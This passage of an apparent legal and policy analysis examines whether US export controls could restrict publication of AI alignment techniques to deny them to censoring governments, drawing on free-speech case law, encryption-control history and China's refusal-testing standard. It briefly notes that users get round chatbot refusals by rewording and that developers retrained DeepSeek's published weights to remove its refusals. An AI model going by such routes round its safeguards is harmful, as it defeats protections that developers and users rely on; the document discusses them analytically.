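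New releases still need a licence, but the spokesperson promised to grant it automatically to companies that open-source AI technology, so that they can export almost as soon as they report. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, reports in *What Is “China's AI Ban”?* (2026) that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. An American team, by contrast, can put its weights online without telling anyone. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting the flow of open models continue while making clear that it can stop it.

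The rules are less clear about new academic papers. Posting a paper does not transfer ownership of a method or license anyone to use it, so it does not seem to require registration unless the ministry asks. But the exemption covers technology that is already public, and the spokesperson's list of exports that qualify for automatic licences includes open-source releases and joint research without mentioning papers. Read strictly, the final catalogue might require a Chinese researcher to get permission before publishing the first description of a restricted training method. The ministry's emphasis on openness makes that reading unlikely in practice, though the announcement does not rule it out.

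### Access, weights and papers

The United States used export controls to restrict access to a model for 18 days. It also wrote a control on private weights but has never enforced it. China's draft controls would cover the weights and underlying technology of its largest models, but not access to them. Neither government has yet used export law to stop an AI paper from being published.

The differences matter because a censoring government needs the method more than it needs an American chatbot. Cutting off its access to Fable 5 would not stop it from training its own model to refuse political questions. A control on private weights would deny it a finished American product, which it would have to retrain anyway. Published weights are even harder to control. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of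 weights once they release them. Only a control on papers, code and know-how would keep the method from spreading. To control papers and public code, BIS would first have to change the exclusion for published material, which it left in place throughout 2025 and 2026.

Unpublished know-how has no such protection unless it comes from fundamental research. BIS could send a laboratory an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before anyone there explained a private training method to certain foreign recipients. That letter would rest on a firmer reading of the law than the one Anthropic received, because explaining a method to a colleague plainly releases it.

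## Legal routes to restricting alignment techniques, and what each would have to survive

The team with the written rulebook is free today to publish its paper, code and weights. Officials could try to stop it in six main ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add an entry to the control list, narrow the exclusion for published work, or send a letter to one organisation. Congress could pass a secrecy law like the one for nuclear weapons. Agencies could attach conditions to research grants or ask authors to submit papers for voluntary review.

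| Route | Who could adopt it | What it reaches in the example | Strongest challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control list entry that leaves the exclusions alone | BIS | Know-how, code and weights that the team keeps private | The team can escape it by publishing |
| Exception to the published exclusion | BIS | Public code, perhaps public weights, and the paper if BIS goes that far | Prior restraint, and the bar on regulating informational materials |
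| Letter to one organisation | BIS | The same private items, at that organisation only | Official discretion without published criteria |
| Secrecy statute on the nuclear model | Congress | All four items, from the moment they exist | Prior restraint |
| Conditions on research funding | Agencies, the president or Congress | All four items, if the team takes the money | Limits on using grants to control speech |
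| Voluntary review | Agencies, companies or journals | Whatever authors choose to submit, mainly papers | None in law, but authors can refuse |

### What the export control act lets BIS control

The Export Control Reform Act (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, 2021) lists the purposes for which officials may control an item. One is to carry out US foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". BIS could therefore cite the act if it restricted a technology because foreign governments might use it to silence people. BIS gave human rights abuses as one reason for its control on model weights, which it never enforced.

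The same part of the act also helps opponents of a control. Officials may restrict exports only to the extent necessary, and only after full consideration of the effect on the economy. Congress declared that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources. Another paragraph allows officials to use their powers only to further "all of the objectives" in the policy section. A judge would more likely read this as requiring officials to weigh the whole list than as requiring each control to further every item on it. Under the literal reading, a control on chatbot training would have to help American forces operate alongside NATO allies, which is one of the listed purposes.

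Section 4817 is a separate power over "emerging and foundational technologies". The president must run a process in which several agencies identify technologies that are essential to US national security and that certain existing controls do not already cover. The agencies must consider three things:

- how the technology is developing in foreign countries
- how a control might affect its development in the United States
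- how well a control would limit its spread abroad

They must also let the public comment. Once they identify a technology, the Commerce Department must control it and, with some exceptions, require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo. An arms embargo counts, so this includes China. The State Department must also ask the international export control groups to adopt the control. If a group has not done so within three years, US officials may decide whether the US should keep the control on its own.

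All three considerations weigh against controlling alignment techniques. Chinese companies already train models on human preferences, a licence requirement would slow American safety work, and the main methods are in published papers. But although officials have to consider these points, the act doesn't say that a technology must satisfy them before it can be controlled.

Section 4817's test does not include human rights, so a control aimed at censorship would fit better under the ordinary power to add items to the list. BIS could make a stronger case under section 4817 by arguing that alignment techniques would add to a rival's military strength, because an army has more use for a model that reliably follows orders. But restricting those techniques might also make a rival's military systems more likely to do something its commanders never intended.

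### The protection for publications

Section 4813(b) bars BIS from controlling the "informational materials" that the emergency sanctions statute protects, and section 4817 contains a similar bar for emerging technologies. The protection, set out in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, has applied since 1994 "regardless of format or medium of transmission", so a paper on a website is clearly covered. Training code is less clearly covered, because the judge in Daniel Bernstein's case held that the protection did not extend to his encryption software.

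The protection has exceptions. One covers material controlled for national security under the old export act. Another covers material controlled under that act for foreign policy reasons, but only where the control promotes non-proliferation or counter-terrorism. Protecting human rights is not a listed purpose, so a control on papers would be hardest to defend if BIS gave the reason that best describes the problem, which is that foreign governments might use the papers to censor.

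Congress repealed the two sections of the old act in 2018, as a note in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* records, but left the references to them in place. One could argue that the exceptions lapsed with those sections, that they still cover whatever was controlled before the repeal, or that they now apply to similar controls under the new act. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a commentary on sanctions law, lists the repeal among the changes that may indirectly affect the protection. The Treasury has long read the exceptions broadly. Its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Information and informational materials*, excludes from the protection items that were controlled under the old act in April 1994 or "thereafter become" controlled under it. Even on the reading most favourable to BIS, a paper controlled only on human rights grounds would stay protected.

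Unwritten know-how is harder to protect this way. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter to Anthropic describes the protection as covering pre-existing materials, but an engineer who advises a foreign laboratory creates the advice during the conversation. The sanctions statute separately protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The engineer could try to rely on that provision, but a laboratory that wants an unpublished training method presumably considers it valuable.

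BIS cannot remove these limits by regulation. Congress could, and it could also write an exception for alignment techniques.

### What researchers could take to court

The act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for rulemaking and court review, but the president must tell two congressional committees in advance about any change to the regulations and explain why. Anyone facing a civil penalty is entitled to a formal hearing within the department. A person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, so few researchers would want to test a new control by ignoring it.

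Challengers could still claim that a control is unconstitutional or that BIS has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Mark and Scher think the second claim would defeat any attempt to classify AI research without a new law. They rely on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could reshape the electricity market. Courts now require such authorisation on questions of major economic or political significance.

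BIS has a better answer to this objection than most agencies would, because its statute defines technology as information and tells officials to control the release of technology to foreigners. That probably covers a rule on private training methods. It is less clear that Congress meant to let BIS require licenses for scientific papers, especially since BIS has for decades treated most published work as outside its regulations. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, and Mark and Scher note that the agency's consistency is one factor.

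In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act. The export act exempts BIS from that statute, so the ruling's direct effect here is uncertain. A judge in a criminal trial would have to interpret the export act anyway.

### A list entry that leaves publications alone

BIS could add "technology" for certain alignment techniques to its export control list and leave the exclusions for published work and fundamental research as they are. A research team could still post its paper, code and weights. But a company that kept a training method secret might need a licence to explain it to a foreign employee in California, depending on which countries BIS applied the control to.

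This is the easiest control to defend under the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit has upheld controls on private transfers of technical knowledge since *Edler* in 1978, and researchers could still speak publicly. The control's practical effects are a bigger problem, because a company could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its method, which would also make it available to censors.

Companies that test models for dangerous biological knowledge already work under controls of this kind. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that many of the best testers are foreign nationals. A company's confidential test results generally do not count as published, so sharing them with a British colleague in San Francisco can be an export. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks.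 In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls.

Existing rules reduce the problem for biology. Many exports of biological technology to 43 allied countries need no licence, and BIS can approve repeated transfers to named people for several years. Bloomfield and colleagues also want a special exception for approved safety testers. BIS could write similar terms for alignment techniques, and would have good reason to. When testers find a way round a model's safeguards, the engineers who fix the weakness have to discuss how the model learned to refuse, and an entry on alignment techniques would cover those discussions.

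### An exception for work that is already public

BIS would have to amend the published exclusion to control public material, as it did for encryption software and gun files. A narrow amendment might cover only ready-to-use software that trains or filters a model so that it withholds political information.

The government would defend such a rule as a control on what the software does. Mark and Scher conclude that judges since Bernstein's case have upheld many restrictions on code because they saw the restrictions as aimed at its function. They cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the trial court let the charges stand.

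A narrow legal restriction could be lawful and still miss most of what a censor needs. It would not cover the team's training code if the team supplied a rule about nerve agents and left users to write their own rules. A carelessly defined restriction, on the other hand, might cover the data that people use to detect censorship. Researchers who study Chinese censorship publish lists of questions that Chinese models refuse to answer, and a censor could feed such a list into a filter.

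A rule that covered the paper would have to go further than the encryption rules did. Printed books, fundamental research, university teaching and patents each have their own exclusion, and BIS would have to narrow several of them to stop the team from publishing another way. BIS could not justify this by what the paper does, as it does with the function of encryption code, because it would be requiring a license for an explanation based on what readers might learn from it.

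### A letter to one company or laboratory

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single organisation, as the Commerce Secretary did to Anthropic in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called that letter an unprecedented use of export law.

The letter relied partly on the power to impose interim controls under section 4817. But that power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires input from several agencies and public comment. If a judge gave those words their ordinary meaning, BIS could not use the interim power on a technology that had never been through that process. It could still rely on section 4813(a)(15), which allows notice to individual exporters and has no such condition.

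Under either section, a letter could cover only items already subject to the regulations, such as a private training method, so it could not stop the rulebook team from sending its manuscript to a journal.

A laboratory could also argue that officials imposed a restriction to punish it. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. In 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism* reports that the government failed to show that Anthropic was a danger. Judges usually defer to officials on national security, but Lin examined the government's evidence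 and rejected it.

### A secrecy law for AI research

Congress could avoid the dispute over BIS's powers by passing a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created. Such a law could cover papers, code, weights and know-how, whoever produced them.

Mark and Scher treat this as the natural model for classifying AI research, and explain why it would be a classic prior restraint. The First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Labelling a paper secret does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers got them, and the restraint came when the government asked judges to stop publication. A secrecy law for AI would likewise become a prior restraint once officials enforced it against a researcher who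 wanted to publish. The government would then have to meet the Pentagon Papers test by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

The government could cite what the bomb had already done as evidence of the danger of nuclear weapons. Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable evidence for AI, and no clear precedent for restraining publication because of speculative risks, even existential ones. They think a licensing scheme for releasing AI models, by contrast, could survive a legal challenge if it had clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a court.

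The paper supports regulation, so its doubts about classification carry some weight, but it is an early attempt. According to the publisher's page (Mark 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*), Alex Mark did most of the work as a supervised fellow, the work falls outside the publisher's usual expertise, and the paper is offered as a starting point.

The law would be hard to enforce even if the courts upheld it. Prosecuting a leaker may require revealing more secrets to prove the case, so agencies often discipline leakers quietly instead. The nuclear rules are also reinforced by the scarcity of materials, since someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The model and computing power needed to train a chatbot to refuse requests are both on sale.

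### Grants and voluntary review

A funding agency could write a publication limit into its grants without relying on export law. Researchers could refuse the money, but many university teams would then have to give up the project. Courts have set some limits on such conditions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving US money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may choose what to fund, but it may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

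In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a trial judge in Washington went further and rejected a contract term that let a federal health agency block researchers from publishing preliminary results of a project it was funding. That ruling doesn't bind other courts. An agency would have a stronger legal case if it followed NSDD-189 and classified the project before awarding the grant.

Voluntary review raises no constitutional problem as long as authors can refuse without being punished, but the reviewers would not know what to object to. The National Security Agency could recognise a cipher it was unable to break or one it used itself. The method in the team's paper can make a model refuse questions about nerve agents or about massacres, so a reviewer would have no basis for objecting to some papers on refusals and not others.

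### Writing the definition

Every compulsory route needs a definition of what it restricts, and exporters have to be able to tell whether an item fits that definition. If BIS defined the item by its method and controlled "technology for training a language model to withhold answers on specified subjects", the rule would cover the team's work on nerve agents, but also a bank's work training its chatbot not to give investment advice. It would miss the separate filter that appears to have deleted Yi-large's answer about Xi Jinping, and it would miss the removal of forbidden subjects from a model's training text. BIS could add filters to the definition, but it would then control the tools that websites use to block spam and abuse.

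BIS might instead define the item by its purpose, as "technology specially designed to make a model withhold lawful political information". This would no longer cover the bank or the nerve-agent rule. It also wouldn't cover the team's paper, since nobody designed it for politics and the censor only changes the rule afterwards. The definition might still cover an American company that trains its chatbot not to recommend a candidate, or a researcher who builds a small censored model to practise detecting censorship. The word "lawful" is also a problem, because the information a censor suppresses is often illegal in the censor's own country. Because this definition singles out speech about politics, a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny.

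The last option is to restrict techniques by recipient, with BIS requiring a licence for any alignment technique if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it for political censorship. This works fairly well for a phone call or a consulting contract, but not for a paper, which has no particular recipient. Even for private transfers, the meaning of "knows" would cause trouble. Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public have to make them refuse some political questions, so an engineer who helps any of them might be said to know. The rule would then stop an American from helping a Chinese company make its chatbot refuse requests for nerve agents.

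Mark and Scher regard DeepSeek's political refusals as censorship of speech, and a refusal to explain a biological weapon as closer to a restriction on conduct. The distinction is reasonable for finished chatbots, since an inspector could question each one and see what it declines to answer, but it doesn't help anyone draft a rule about the training method, which is the same for both.

A court would probably find the recipient-based definition the most acceptable of the three, because it does not restrict general publication. However, it also does the least to stop the method from spreading.

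### Whether algorithms and weights are speech

The paper is plainly speech. Whether the code and the weights are also speech depends on how a court thinks people use them. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. People write training algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are numbers that a machine uses to produce an answer, and people don't debate them individually. Mark and Scher compare this to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas to builders but whose lift shafts are not speech.

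Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, and say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in Bernstein's case. That overstates the ruling, because the judges expressed no opinion on object code. Mark and Scher also warn that a company's algorithms might get less protection than Bernstein's program did, because he was an academic and the company is guarding its property.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, had argued at greater length against First Amendment protection for weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He was responding to a public comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". He compared a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python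 can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

He also borrowed an argument from Orin Kerr, another law professor, that a padlock is not speech even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. Otherwise, anything that people can learn about by encountering it would be speech, a point the Third Circuit later made with its example of the bank robbery.

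Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He thinks this would rarely happen, because most people use models that run on a company's servers. The First Amendment would also apply if someone released weights to protest regulation, but the government could still win under the test from the draft-card case. He rejects the argument that weights deserve protection as scientific data, because people mainly use them to run the model.

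The best reply is that alignment researchers do use weights to communicate. When the rulebook team claims that its model refuses reliably, other researchers need the weights to look inside the model and test the claim, much as they might need the data behind a medical trial. The Third Circuit's test, which depends on who is communicating and for what purpose, allows that argument. So does the Second Circuit's DVD ruling, which did not exclude object code from protection.

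Rozenshtein is probably right about a large commercial model that most people download to use. His argument is weaker for a small experimental model that a team releases alongside a paper. He expressly excludes academic research and readable source code, so even if courts accept his argument in full, the government would gain no power over the paper.

Although a spoken explanation is more obviously speech than a file of numbers, know-how is easier to control because the courts have focused on the private transfer of a skill to a particular foreigner.

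### Whether censorship abroad is a good enough reason

An alignment paper harms people only after a government and a company have made their own choices. A foreign government decides which subjects to forbid and keeps better-informed competitors out of the market. A company there adapts the paper's method and trains a model with it. Users then get a refusal where they might have had an answer. An American author controls none of this, and the harm may come years after publication.

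That sequence fits very poorly with a test that requires direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Censorship can also be reversed, so even the reasoning behind the hydrogen bomb injunction would not support a restraint here.

The government would do better to avoid that test. Mark and Scher argue that the Supreme Court set a much lower bar in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the case about training terrorist groups, by not requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They also note that even strict scrutiny does not require a rule to be perfectly tailored, as the Court explained in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015).

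*Holder* covered only speech directed to listed groups, and it concerned violence against the United States and its allies. Freedom of information for people in China is a legitimate aim of US foreign policy, and Congress has said so in the export act, but that does not make it a compelling reason to restrict what Americans may publish. A judge might also find it strange for the government to require licenses for American research papers to protect free expression.

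Officials could expect more deference if they described the danger as military. They would then need evidence of a military danger, but Ball and Hackemann's evidence is about chatbots that refuse to discuss the Communist Party.

Precedent supports the presumption against prior restraints, controls on private transfers of technical data, and at least some protection for source code.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech or whether the government may classify private research, so the rest is prediction. A court that followed the existing cases would very probably strike down a licence requirement for alignment papers, and would probably uphold a well-drafted control on private know-how. The outcome for public training code is the hardest to predict, because it would depend on the evidence about how people use the code and on which circuit heard the case. The outcome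 for weights is almost as uncertain, although the government would start with an advantage.

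## Whether a restriction would keep the methods from censoring governments

Even if a restriction on alignment techniques survived in court, it might not keep them from a government that wanted them. The best evidence comes from US export controls on encryption, which lasted for decades and whose effectiveness was disputed. The controls probably slowed the use of strong encryption by ordinary people and businesses, but they did little to stop major governments from using it. A state that censors chatbots is more like those governments than like ordinary people or businesses.

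### How much encryption was available abroad

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used a cipher with longer keys than DES, the 56-bit American standard. The researchers, from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. Their count came seven months before the US government relaxed its export rules in January 2000.

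Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that wanted looser rules, helped pay for the report. The count is still credible because the report lists the products by name, but it shows only what foreigners could obtain, not how many of them used the products or how well the products worked. After buying or downloading some foreign products, Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were about as good as American ones on average.

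In 1996 a National Research Council committee had been less impressed. It read brochures and manuals collected for an earlier edition of the same survey and found many products that a knowledgeable attacker could break. Several used DES, a sound and public cipher, but handled the keys badly. One British program accepted a one-character key. The committee said it had no reason to think comparable American products were safer.

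Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise during a later dispute, over whether governments should require companies to build into their products a way for the police to read encrypted data. They invited suggestions through a blog and newsletter with more than 250,000 readers, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Of those 546, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source. They call these figures a lower bound.

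The 2016 survey was done long after the main controls had ended, so it can't show what they achieved. It is better evidence of how easily a project can leave a country. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. The company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year. An alignment team that objected to a licence requirement could also move, although its American members would remain subject to some US rules abroad.

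### What the controls delayed

Supporters of the encryption controls could accept all these counts and still say that the policy worked. According to the National Research Council, its two main purposes were to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed and to delay the spread and use of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials knew that they would eventually lose much of their ability to listen in.

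The committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the rules limited the encryption they could build into exported products. Few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. Anyone could download a separate encryption program, but most people used whatever came with their browser or word processor.

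That was valuable to an intelligence agency. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that an agency has a fraction of a second to decide whether an intercepted message is worth recording. If few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting, but if many people do, even weak encryption can overwhelm the agency's equipment.

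In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau write that the United States tried for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption and succeeded for forty of them. Their assessment is more persuasive because they opposed the controls. They write that the government failed to control research and publication but soon realised that it could control deployment. They attribute the policy's collapse to the internet, the growth of electronic commerce, and open-source software, to which programmers abroad could add encryption themselves.

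Some of that success may have come from a lack of demand. For much of the period, few people outside governments and banks wanted encryption, and the National Research Council could not separate the effect of the controls from that of general indifference to security. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, intelligence agencies lost very little when the controls ended, because encryption was expensive, hard to set up and slow. If few people adopted it even then, the controls were not the only obstacle.

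Officials made it difficult for outsiders to judge whether encryption controls worked. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *2001 Foreign Policy Report* said that controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, though it acknowledged that controls on proprietary products were easier to enforce than controls on open-source software. But the 1996 presidential order that moved encryption to the Commerce Department had said that exports could do harm even if similar products were available abroad. It also said that the government could not disclose the facts about foreign availability, or let a court review them, without revealing classified information.

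Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. That is true of how well encryption controls limited availability, but less clearly true of how well they limited use, at least until the mid-1990s.

### The weaknesses the controls left behind

The controls also made Americans less safe. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in shops and a download with weaker encryption that foreigners were also allowed to have. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Many other companies sold a single weak version everywhere to avoid the cost of supporting two.

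Some of the damage lasted much longer than the rules. Browsers and websites protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. To comply with the export rules of the 1990s, its designers included "export-grade" options that limited the keys used to agree on a shared secret to 512 bits. (These keys work differently from the 40-bit and 56-bit keys of ordinary ciphers and must be much longer to give the same protection.) After the rules changed, many website operators left the weak options switched on. *Attack of the week*, a 2015 cryptography blog post on the problem, recalls that people generally believed almost no servers still offered them.

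*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes FREAK, an attack that researchers announced in March 2015. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example by controlling a public wireless network. When the browser requests a strong connection, the attacker changes the request to one for an export-grade key, and the website sends a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this weaker key, but a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker can then work out the website's private key and read or alter the traffic.

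Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports, from scans of the whole public internet, that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted export-grade keys on the day the attack was announced. Among the million most popular domain names, the share was 9.6 per cent. Visitors were at risk only if their browser also had the bug, as versions of Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome did.

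The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. It targeted Diffie and Hellman's 1976 method for agreeing on a secret key. The method relies on a large prime number. In early 2015, 8.4 per cent of the million most popular secure sites were vulnerable, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) that 92 per cent of those sites used one of the same two 512-bit primes. After a week of calculations for each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

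These percentages count sites that were open to attack, whether or not anyone attacked them. Even so, 15 years after the government relaxed a rule meant to weaken foreigners' security, the rule was still weakening security for Americans as well.

A ban on publishing alignment papers would not introduce a flaw into a protocol, but a licensing scheme might do something similar if BIS let companies export only the less reliable of two methods for making a model refuse. A company that wanted to sell one model worldwide would then have a reason to use that method for its American customers too.

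### What a censoring government already has

The encryption controls worked best on people who used whatever encryption came with their software and worst on major powers, which, as the National Research Council noted, designed their own and could make it practically unbreakable. The council's committee expected users with more money and more at stake to be more likely to build their own. A government that wants its country's chatbots to avoid certain subjects has a great deal at stake, and it can order companies to do the work.

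Most of what those companies need is already public. Besides the original method of training on human preferences, they can use direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford published in 2023. It trains the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The rule-based methods from Anthropic and OpenAI are public too.

Chinese researchers have added methods and data of their own. In 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation, which has a model write several answers to the same request and scores them against one another. This takes less computing power than the older procedure, which trains an additional model alongside the chatbot. In 2023 researchers at Peking University released BeaverTails, a collection of more than 300,000 questions and answers labelled as harmful or harmless. A censor would have to replace the labels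 but could copy the format and the method of collecting them.

| What the censor needs | Where it can come from now | What a US control on new papers would change |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Chinese companies, several of which publish their weights | Nothing |
| A list of forbidden subjects | The government itself | Nothing |
| A way to train refusals | Published American and Chinese methods | Access to later American improvements |
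| Examples to train on | Company staff, or answers written by another model | Very little |
| Filters around the model | Software that Chinese internet companies already run | Nothing |
| Practical experience | Companies that have already trained censored models | Nothing directly, as it is mostly unwritten |

### China's rules and its test for refusals

China requires every AI service open to the public to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025.

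A Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets out how developers should test their models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). CSET said an earlier draft was aimed mainly at content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

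According to a summary of the standard by Tech Jacks Solutions, a developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model is tested on 300 of them and must refuse at least 95 per cent, so it can answer up to 15 and still pass. In a separate test of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The summary also lists a non-refusal rate, which checks that the model doesn't refuse questions it should answer. Companies reportedly prepare 5,000 to 10,000 forbidden prompts for the regulator, far more than the minimum of 500.

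Most of the 700 models must have gone through the process before the new standard took effect, but its 2024 predecessor also required a bank of questions that models should refuse. So Chinese companies have been meeting the regulator's demands with the methods they already have. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the new standard's stricter measures, because the companies compete fiercely and release new models often. If officials don't insist on the full standard, companies have even less need for a better method.

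Tests of the models show that the censorship works, though imperfectly. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, the 2025 audit of DeepSeek, compared the reasoning the model displayed with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the answer. This suggests that the model had learned the facts and that later training taught it to leave them out. A user who can see the reasoning may therefore learn what the answer omits, though a better training method might prevent this.

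### What withholding later methods would change

The basic methods are already public, so a restriction could keep only improvements from a censoring government. Some improvements would hardly matter to that government. For example, a cheaper way to collect preferences would save money for companies that can already afford the work.

A method that made refusals more precise would be more useful. A Chinese company has to refuse forbidden questions without annoying customers by refusing ordinary ones about history or economics, and the regulator checks for both kinds of mistake. A method that helped models refuse disguised questions would also be useful, because users can often get round a refusal by rewording the request.

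The strongest candidate for secrecy may be a method that makes refusals hard to remove. Other developers retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had avoided, which they could do because DeepSeek had published the weights. With a reliable way to prevent such retraining, a censor could release a model openly and keep its political refusals in place. But safety researchers want such a method too, because anyone can download an open model and train away its refusal to help with a biological weapon, and developers have no dependable way to prevent this.

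Even for a method like this, an American control would delay censoring governments only if nobody else found or published it. The encryption controls benefited from American companies' dominance of the software market, but American developers do not dominate open AI models in the same way. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the figure suggests that Chinese developers do not depend on American products.

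The two authors also argue that denying access speeds up foreign competitors. They cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai clearly did not build the model overnight, so the example is better evidence of good marketing than of the order causing new research. They are more convincing on the broader point that customers look elsewhere when access to an American product can disappear in an evening.

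A researcher in Beijing who could no longer read American work on refusals would still have papers from Britain, Canada and China, and might cite and extend those instead. To prevent that, the United States would need its allies to adopt the same control. It achieved something similar for encryption in 1998, when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, agreed to control exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But by 2000 the European Union was removing controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners.

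Smaller governments with no leading AI laboratory are the least likely to train a chatbot from a research paper. They could instead buy a censored model or filter from a Chinese company, and China's draft export controls would affect that sale more than any American rule on publication.

### What safety research would lose

Navaie's small sample suggested that outside researchers already check few claims about alignment. A licence requirement would discourage such checks further, because a team that wanted a colleague abroad to test its method would have to ask the government first or leave that colleague out.

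Researchers might also avoid work that the rule did not cover. One company told the National Research Council that it had removed every encryption feature from a product to avoid trouble with export controls, even those the rules exempted. For similar reasons, most websites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, stripped out its encryption code, which made the program harder to use for its main purpose. If an entry on alignment techniques were vague, a laboratory's lawyers might well advise the same caution.

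Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American AI laboratories at up to 70 per cent. Fewer would need a licence, since some will be US citizens or permanent residents, but a company would still have to work out who could attend which meeting.

The loss abroad could be worse. Chinese law requires companies to make their models refuse certain political questions, so they will find a way to do it with or without American papers. They are under less pressure to stop models from helping with biological weapons, a danger that ChinaTalk noticed was missing from the draft national standard. If better methods became harder to get, companies would presumably concentrate on the refusals that the regulator tests. The restriction would then weaken other safeguards while leaving political censorship largely intact.

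The consequences would reach beyond China. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and so does a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June 2026. Americans can download the same Qwen weights. Anyone who builds on a Chinese model takes on its weaknesses as well as its abilities, unless they retrain it.

This argument depends on Chinese developers using foreign safety research. If they ignored it, withholding it would do little harm, but it would also do little to hinder censorship. A supporter of restriction would need to show that Chinese companies adopt new methods to make models refuse political requests but not to make them refuse dangerous ones.

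### Whether know-how is easier to hold back

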